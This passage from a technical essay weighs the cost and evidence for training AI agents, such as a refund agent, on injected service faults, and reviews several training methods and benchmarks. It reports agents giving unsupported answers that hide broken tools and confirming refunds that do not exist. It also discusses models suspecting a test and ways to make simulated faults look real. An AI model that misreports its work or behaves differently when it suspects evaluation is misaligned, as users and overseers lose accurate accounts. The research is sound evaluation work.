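Placing a fault later in a rollout requires extra turns. In early versions of *SayDo*, the hazard came immediately and models often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks before it. A refund sandbox could similarly let a few calls succeed before the first fault, and in some rollouts place the fault at the end.

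A realistic fault frequency takes the most compute to imitate. With faults in 20% of responses, 89% of ten-call rollouts contain at least one. At 1%, only 10% do, so trainers would need about nine times as many rollouts to get the same number containing faults. Leaving most groups fault-free and keeping a high rate in the rest takes less compute. The agent still gets many fault-free rollouts, and the clustering resembles real outages, which tend to cause several failures in a row.

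Variation is only a partial remedy. In *Learning to Fold*, it made the robot more robust but no better at rescuing a cloth it had already crumpled. Similarly, an agent trained on many different timeout messages still needs practice recovering from half-finished refunds.

### Outages that don't end

Some outages have to last, so that a 503 doesn't always lead to a successful retry. The injector can draw the number of failing calls at random, so some faults clear on the first retry, some on the fourth and some never. Faults that never clear require relaxing the rule that every task must have a recovery, and the verifier has to reward an agent that tells the customer the truth about the failure.

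Checking such a message is harder than counting refunds. A language model can judge it, but this adds one model call per rollout, and some verdicts will be wrong. Alternatively, engineers can give the agent a tool for reporting problems, with fields for the service and for whether the refund went through, and write code that compares the report with the fault log. The deployed agent then needs the same tool.

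The share of permanent outages, u, also has to be chosen carefully. With the rewards in the earlier table, a careless retry averages 1 − u and an immediate report averages u. If u is 5%, the careless agent still averages 0.95, and only one group in twenty contains a permanent outage that could correct it. If u is 50%, giving up at once earns as much as retrying carelessly, and an agent may settle into giving up before it learns to do better.

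Current models may already lean toward stopping. When Xu and Wu told them only the cause of a rate limit or a missing permission, at least 89% of trials ended without a repair. It therefore seems reasonable to start with a modest share of permanent outages, perhaps 10% to 20%, and add more if the agent begins to confirm refunds that don't exist.

### A classifier for injected faults

Engineers can also search for signatures systematically. They collect real and injected faults, train a classifier to tell them apart, and test it on examples it hasn't seen. If it succeeds, they find out which details it used, remove them and repeat. The classifier should see what the agent sees, including the calls after the fault, because some signatures, such as every 503 clearing on the first retry, only appear across several calls. The real and injected examples should also come from similar tasks, as in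 the UK comparison, or the classifier may learn to tell the tasks apart instead of the faults.

With n test examples, half of them real, a classifier that only guesses will rarely score above

0.5 + 0.98 / √n

This is about 60% for 100 examples and 55% for 400. The larger test needs 200 real faults. If one refund call in a thousand times out, collecting 200 timeouts takes about 200,000 refund calls, so a small shop would have to pool errors from many tools. Even if this classifier scores near 50%, a stronger model might still be able to tell real faults from artificial ones.

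Ahlqvist and colleagues built something close to this for simulated safety tests. The simulator drafts four versions of its next action and revises each one twice, using criticism from a copy of the model under test. Another copy picks the version that looks most like real use. With this method, the share of pairs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the simulated conversation as more realistic than the real one rose from 10% to 26%. For Opus 4.8, it rose from 2% to 7%, so both models could still usually tell the difference.

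The method used about as much computing as running each test for 235 turns instead of 30. That would be far too much computing for every tool response in training, but engineers could apply the method once to a library of error messages and reuse the results.

It also made the tests less suited to their purpose, because the most realistic next action was often not the one the test needed. With faults, the same preference for realism would favor common, easily explained errors and remove the lost reply after a successful refund, a rare case that the sandbox exists to teach. Engineers should choose the faults themselves and use the classifier only to adjust how those faults look.

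## Whether the training gain justifies the cost

The case for paying to train agents with injected faults depends on four claims: faults seriously harm agents, the training reduces that harm, it doesn't damage ordinary performance, and nothing cheaper works as well. The first claim has strong support. The last is the weakest, and it is probably false for one company's refund agent.

### How much damage faults do

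Iannillo and colleagues tested two open models, gpt-oss with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three agent frameworks. Each combination attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions: no proxy, a proxy that changed nothing, and a proxy that injected faults. Over these 1,350 runs, faults cut the average task-completion score by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The drop was 67% after excluding fault-injection runs in which no fault occurred.

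Even the worst combination of model and framework completed 88% of its faulty runs, but the answers were much poorer. In 27 of the 450 runs with the fault-injecting proxy, the agent gave a plausible answer with little or no evidence from its tools. One agent did every unit conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Agents gave such unsupported answers almost as often without faults (21 runs), so the faults don't explain most of them, but these answers can hide a broken tool from the user.

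The larger model was no more resilient than the smaller one. Both kept about the same share of their fault-free scores. The estimated difference was −0.009, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.39 to 0.37, so a sizable difference in either direction remains possible. The models also scored almost the same without faults (8.37 and 8.13), so this is a weak test of whether more capable models handle faults better. Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models and also found no reliable benefit from size. In their tests, runtime errors lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average, and by more for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 (37.7 points) than for the 8-billion one (29.3).

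These drops don't measure how much of the damage training could undo. Nearly all the faults that MCP-Injector delivered were permanent, and even a perfect agent would presumably lose points on a task whose tools never work again. Faults also occurred in 88% of the runs meant to contain them, while a deployed agent might encounter one in a small fraction of its tasks.

### What noise adds to training

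Chen and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of injected faults. Their method, NoisyAgent, starts with clean rollouts and makes the noise harder as the agent adapts. For each kind of noise, the trainer measures

Δ = success rate in clean rollouts − success rate in noisy rollouts

When Δ, the gap between the success rates on clean and noisy rollouts, falls below 0.05, the trainer makes the noise harder and increases the share of noisy rollouts, up to half. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 75% of clean rollouts and 60% of those with timeouts. The timeouts then stay at their current level until the agent succeeds in more than 70% of the rollouts that include them.

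The team also trained the same models with the same algorithm but without noise. The scores in the table are averages over six domains, including retail customer service and food delivery. The scores under noise come from AgentNoiseBench.

| Model size and training | Clean tests | Noisy tests | Share kept under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, without noise | 28.6 | 22.1 | 77% |
| 8 billion, with noise | 29.9 | 25.9 | 86% |
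| 32 billion, without noise | 35.9 | 27.5 | 76% |
| 32 billion, with noise | 37.7 | 32.1 | 85% |

Training with noise raised scores on the noisy tests by 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger one. Without it, the larger model kept no greater a share of its clean score on those tests than the smaller one did. Adding noise to the smaller model's training improved its score on the noisy tests about 70% as much as making the model four times as large did. This is a strong argument for fault training, since a larger model costs more to run on every task.

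But service faults were only part of this noise. Another language model, with 72 billion parameters, made some simulated customers vague, inconsistent or long-winded, and altered some tool responses by adding errors, cutting them short or making them misleading. The main results don't separate the two kinds of noise, so some of the gain may come from coping with difficult customers.

AgentNoiseBench also tests agents on much the same categories of noise that NoisyAgent trains them on, and eight of NoisyAgent's twelve authors helped create the benchmark. The results therefore show that agents can learn to handle familiar kinds of noise, but they are weaker evidence that agents can handle unfamiliar kinds.

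Meituan, the Chinese delivery company that employs several of the NoisyAgent authors, used a similar curriculum for a model with 560 billion parameters. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes training across more than 10,000 environments in over 20 domains, with up to 32,000 running at once on about 400 machines. The team gradually made several types of noise more complex and credits this curriculum with the gains under noisy conditions mentioned earlier. The model's headline scores, such as 88.2% on τ²-bench, don't isolate the noise's contribution, because they also reflect new training data, new environments and a new training system. The result suggests that the method works for large models, but it isn't independent confirmation of NoisyAgent.

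### Agent-Reflex and the rest of its recipe

Agent-Reflex has the largest gains, but they are also the hardest to attribute to the injected faults. Dong and colleagues train it in three stages, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model as NoisyAgent.

First, nine models attempt 60 tasks in each of 557 environments with injected faults, for a total of about 300,000 rollouts. One of the nine, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compares successes with failures on the same task and writes 1,170 recovery rules. One rule, for a hotel-booking service, is to treat a new payment link as a booking that has begun, not as a completed payment.

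The second stage turns the rules into examples. The software restores the sandbox to just before an agent's first mistake, shows the agent the relevant rule and lets it continue. If the verifier accepts the result, the team keeps the example but deletes the rule from the text, so the model has to learn the behavior without the hint. In other examples, the agent restarts the task or receives a correction from the user. The model trains on 54,000 examples in all.

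Reinforcement learning comes third, with faults in two of every eight rollouts. The trainer also computes how likely each of the agent's words would have been had it seen the rule, and reinforces the words that the rule makes more likely. This gives the agent feedback on individual decisions as well as on the final result.

Agent-Reflex scored 29.1 on AgentNoiseBench, compared with 12.3 for the untrained model. Much of this gain reflects greater general ability. On the customer-service half, its clean score rose from 26.2 to 62.1 and its score under tool noise rose from 14.1 to 38.4. Agent-Reflex kept 62% of its clean score under tool noise, compared with 54% for the untrained model and 55% for EnvScaler, which was trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. On the other half, Agent-Reflex kept 54%, the untrained model 29% and EnvScaler 32%. These percentages are useful only for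 comparing the models, because the noisy test is scored more strictly than the clean one.

Agent-Reflex seems more robust, and its faults came from real logs rather than from the test's own categories. But the team never ran the full recipe without faults. Its experiments removed one type of example at a time, or all or part of the word-by-word feedback, and each removal lowered the score. Removing the first type, in which the agent repairs its own mistake, lowered it the most (by 4.6 points on the customer-service half). Changing the share of faulty rollouts in the third stage made little difference. The faults may still be necessary, since the first two stages use them too, but this result gives trainers no reason to use faults in more than a quarter of third-stage rollouts.

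### Ordinary performance

Training with noise raised Chen and colleagues' clean scores by 1.3 points for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger one. This supports the third claim, but only for a controlled amount of noise. When the team put noise in every rollout, the smaller model's clean score on food delivery was 14.75, compared with 21.25 after training without noise and 13.75 before any training. Its noisy score was also lower, at 13.25 compared with 16.00 after clean training. A fault profile with too much noise can therefore waste nearly the whole training run.

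A second warning comes from Dong and colleagues, who trained their own version of NoisyAgent because no finished model was available. It scored 35.6 on the tool-calling test BFCL, compared with 40.4 for the untrained model. The noise may not have caused the drop, since reinforcement learning on a narrow set of tasks can cause a similar one, as it did for the agent trained with Simia's method. Dong and colleagues report no matching version trained without noise, so their result can't separate the two causes.

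Test scores also don't measure the cost of running the model. In ordinary retail conversations, the NoisyAgent model wrote about twice as many tokens outside its reasoning as the model trained without noise (3,923 compared with 1,982), and about 24% more with reasoning included. Its answers may be clearer, but the company pays for the extra text in every conversation, including the great majority in which nothing fails.

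### Training on bad data without broken services

ToolRL-DR, a method from Zhou and colleagues, is the alternative that takes the least engineering work. It needs no proxy, mock service or fault log. It replaces about 4,000 clean training examples with versions that contain typos, duplicate tools or misleading descriptions, and leaves the training code unchanged. The modified examples don't include runtime errors such as timeouts.

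A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way still handled runtime errors better. When the first tool call failed, its accuracy fell by 23.1 points, 27% less than the 31.5-point drop for the version trained on clean examples. Clean accuracy stayed about the same (64.3% and 63.8%). If a few thousand altered examples can reduce the drop this much, a team should at least try them before building a fault injector.

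The comparison with the untrained model makes the result look different:

| Training | Accuracy without errors | Accuracy after a runtime error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Altered examples | 64.3% | 41.2% |

Clean training may have made the model worse at handling errors, so part of ToolRL-DR's benefit may come from avoiding this harm. The margins of error are about seven points, so the decline from 37.1% to 32.3% could be chance. If the decline is real, it strengthens the case for including some kind of disorder in training, though not necessarily injected faults.

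The test also measures a narrow skill, because each task requires only one correct tool call and repeating that call after the error earns full credit. The model trained on altered examples gave up 140 fewer times over about 1,200 trials, but made 34 more wrong calls. That is a good tradeoff for a product search, but if a refund went through and the reply was lost, the test would give full credit for issuing it again.

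### Learning from the agent's own mistakes

Agents make plenty of mistakes without any help from a fault injector. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, turn those mistakes into practice at recovery:

1. The agent attempts a task in the usual way, and the trainer updates the model.
2. If a tool call was wrong, a 32-billion-parameter model writes a realistic error message for it. This model sees the correct call but has instructions not to reveal it.
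3. The trainer adds the failed call and the message to the conversation, then samples several new attempts from that point.
4. These attempts form their own group, so the update compares different responses to the same error.

The last step helps with hard tasks, on which ordinary group training may produce eight failures and no training signal. It also keeps the practice relevant, because the errors change as the agent improves.

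An 8-billion-parameter model trained with Fission-GRPO scored 46.75% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, compared with 42.75% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The share of tasks it completed after making an error rose by 5.7 points. Zhang and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal numbers of updates, to check whether extra practice alone explained the gain. Fission-GRPO still led by 5.0 points with 432 updates and by 2.4 with 312. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring gain per unit of cost, but it leaves out the cost of running the model that writes the error messages.

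More than two-thirds of the improvement came from messages that explained the problem, since the score was 44.00% with one generic message for every error. A real timeout gives the agent very little information. The method also gives the agent no practice with the case that matters in the refund problem, where a correct request succeeds but the reply is lost. It trains the agent on badly formed requests, which the payments service rejects without moving any money, so the agent can safely correct and resend them.

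*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) uses failures to choose new tasks. One language model looks for recurring mistakes in recent rollouts, and another writes tasks that target them. If the agent keeps refunding the wrong lamp, for example, it gets tasks with orders that contain several similar lamps. To ensure each task can be solved, the software carries out a valid sequence of tool calls, then writes a customer request to match it.

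SENTINEL raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the retail part of τ²-bench from 66.4% to 74.9%, while reinforcement learning on general tasks raised it to 69.0%. The gap was larger for a model that had already trained on example conversations. SENTINEL raised that model's score from 74.3% to 78.1%, while general training lowered it to 68.1%. These results cover only one domain, and Wang and colleagues didn't inject service faults. Their reward also subtracts 0.15 for each consecutive identical tool call, which would penalize an agent for sensibly repeating a lookup after a short outage.

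The strongest argument for SENTINEL over fault injection is that the starting model failed a third of its tasks even with no faults injected. If service faults affect 1% of a deployed agent's tasks, perfect recovery can raise its overall success rate by at most one point, while SENTINEL beat general training by 5.9 points. Fault training is more valuable only if faults are much more common or cause much more expensive mistakes. A double refund costs more than an unanswered question, but probably not many times more than a refund for the wrong item.

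A trainer could also borrow from Fission-GRPO by starting a group of rollouts from copies of a sandbox that has just lost the reply to a refund request, so that the agent gets more practice deciding what to do next.

### A rule in the software

For the refund timeout, the best rival may be a few lines of ordinary code between the agent and the payments service:

```
refund(charge, amount, customer_request):
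    key = saved key for customer_request
    reply = send(charge, amount, key)

    if reply is a timeout:
        look for a refund with this key
        return "refund found" or "status still unknown"

    return reply
```

If the agent retries a payment, the second request carries the same idempotency key, so the payments service ignores the duplicate. This works whether or not the model has learned anything about timeouts. In Xu's crash experiments, the version that combined a key with a record of actions and a check of the target system never repeated an effect. Deleting bad advice from error messages, as Xu and Wu did, takes similarly little engineering work.

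Agent frameworks may also differ in how much they lose under faults. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, LangChain lost 4.26 points, and the other two frameworks lost 0.93 and 0.84 points more than that. This evidence is only suggestive. Only one of the two differences reached statistical significance, and only narrowly, without correction for multiple comparisons. The framework with the largest loss also made more calls and therefore encountered more faults.

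Software rules only handle problems that an engineer has foreseen. The refund code can't detect a wrong price in an order or determine what to tell a customer when the status is still unknown. It also needs a service that accepts keys or provides a reliable list of refunds. Engineers can't write a special rule for every tool when an agent works with hundreds of unfamiliar ones, so general training is more attractive for that agent than for a refund agent with three services.

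### Gain per dollar

None of these papers reports the gain per dollar. The table lists their comparisons with similar training that lacked the method's main component. The tests differ too much to rank the methods by the size of their gains.

| Method | Gain | Service faults in the test? |
|---|---|---|
| NoisyAgent, 8 billion parameters | 3.8 points | Injected, along with difficult users |
| Agent-Reflex | No comparison without faults | Injected, along with difficult users |
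| ToolRL-DR | 8.9 points after a runtime error | Injected |
| Fission-GRPO | 4.0 points, or 2.4 to 5.0 with equal updates | None injected |
| SENTINEL | 5.9 points | None injected |

Every measured gain against service faults comes from a test with artificial faults, and no controlled comparison has tested these methods during real outages. An agent might therefore do well on AgentNoiseBench and still send a duplicate refund after a real timeout. No study has compared fault training, training on the agent's own mistakes and better software at the same budget.

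Without such a study, a company has to estimate the value itself. The saving per task is roughly

f × g × L

where f is the share of tasks with a relevant fault, g is the increase in the share of those faults that the agent handles correctly, and L is the loss from mishandling one. Suppose one refund in a thousand times out, training raises correct handling by 20 percentage points, and each mistake costs $50 in lost money and staff time. The saving is one cent per refund.

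With the earlier assumptions, a hand-written mock service and 45,000 faulty rollouts cost about $17,000. The shop would save about 1 cent per refund, so it would need 1.7 million refunds to recover this. At 10,000 refunds a month, that would take 14 years, and the shop would have replaced both the model and the payments service by then. If 1% of refunds time out, the shop needs 170,000 refunds, or 17 months. Longer answers could cancel the 1-cent saving in the first case. The NoisyAgent model writes roughly 2,200 extra tokens in an ordinary retail conversation, which cost 1.1 cents at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens.

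The cost is much easier to justify for a company that trains a general model, because thousands of businesses may share it and use the model with many tools and faults that no one has written rules for. A single shop would usually do better to write the refund code first, then check its logs to see whether the remaining failures come from its services or from the agent.
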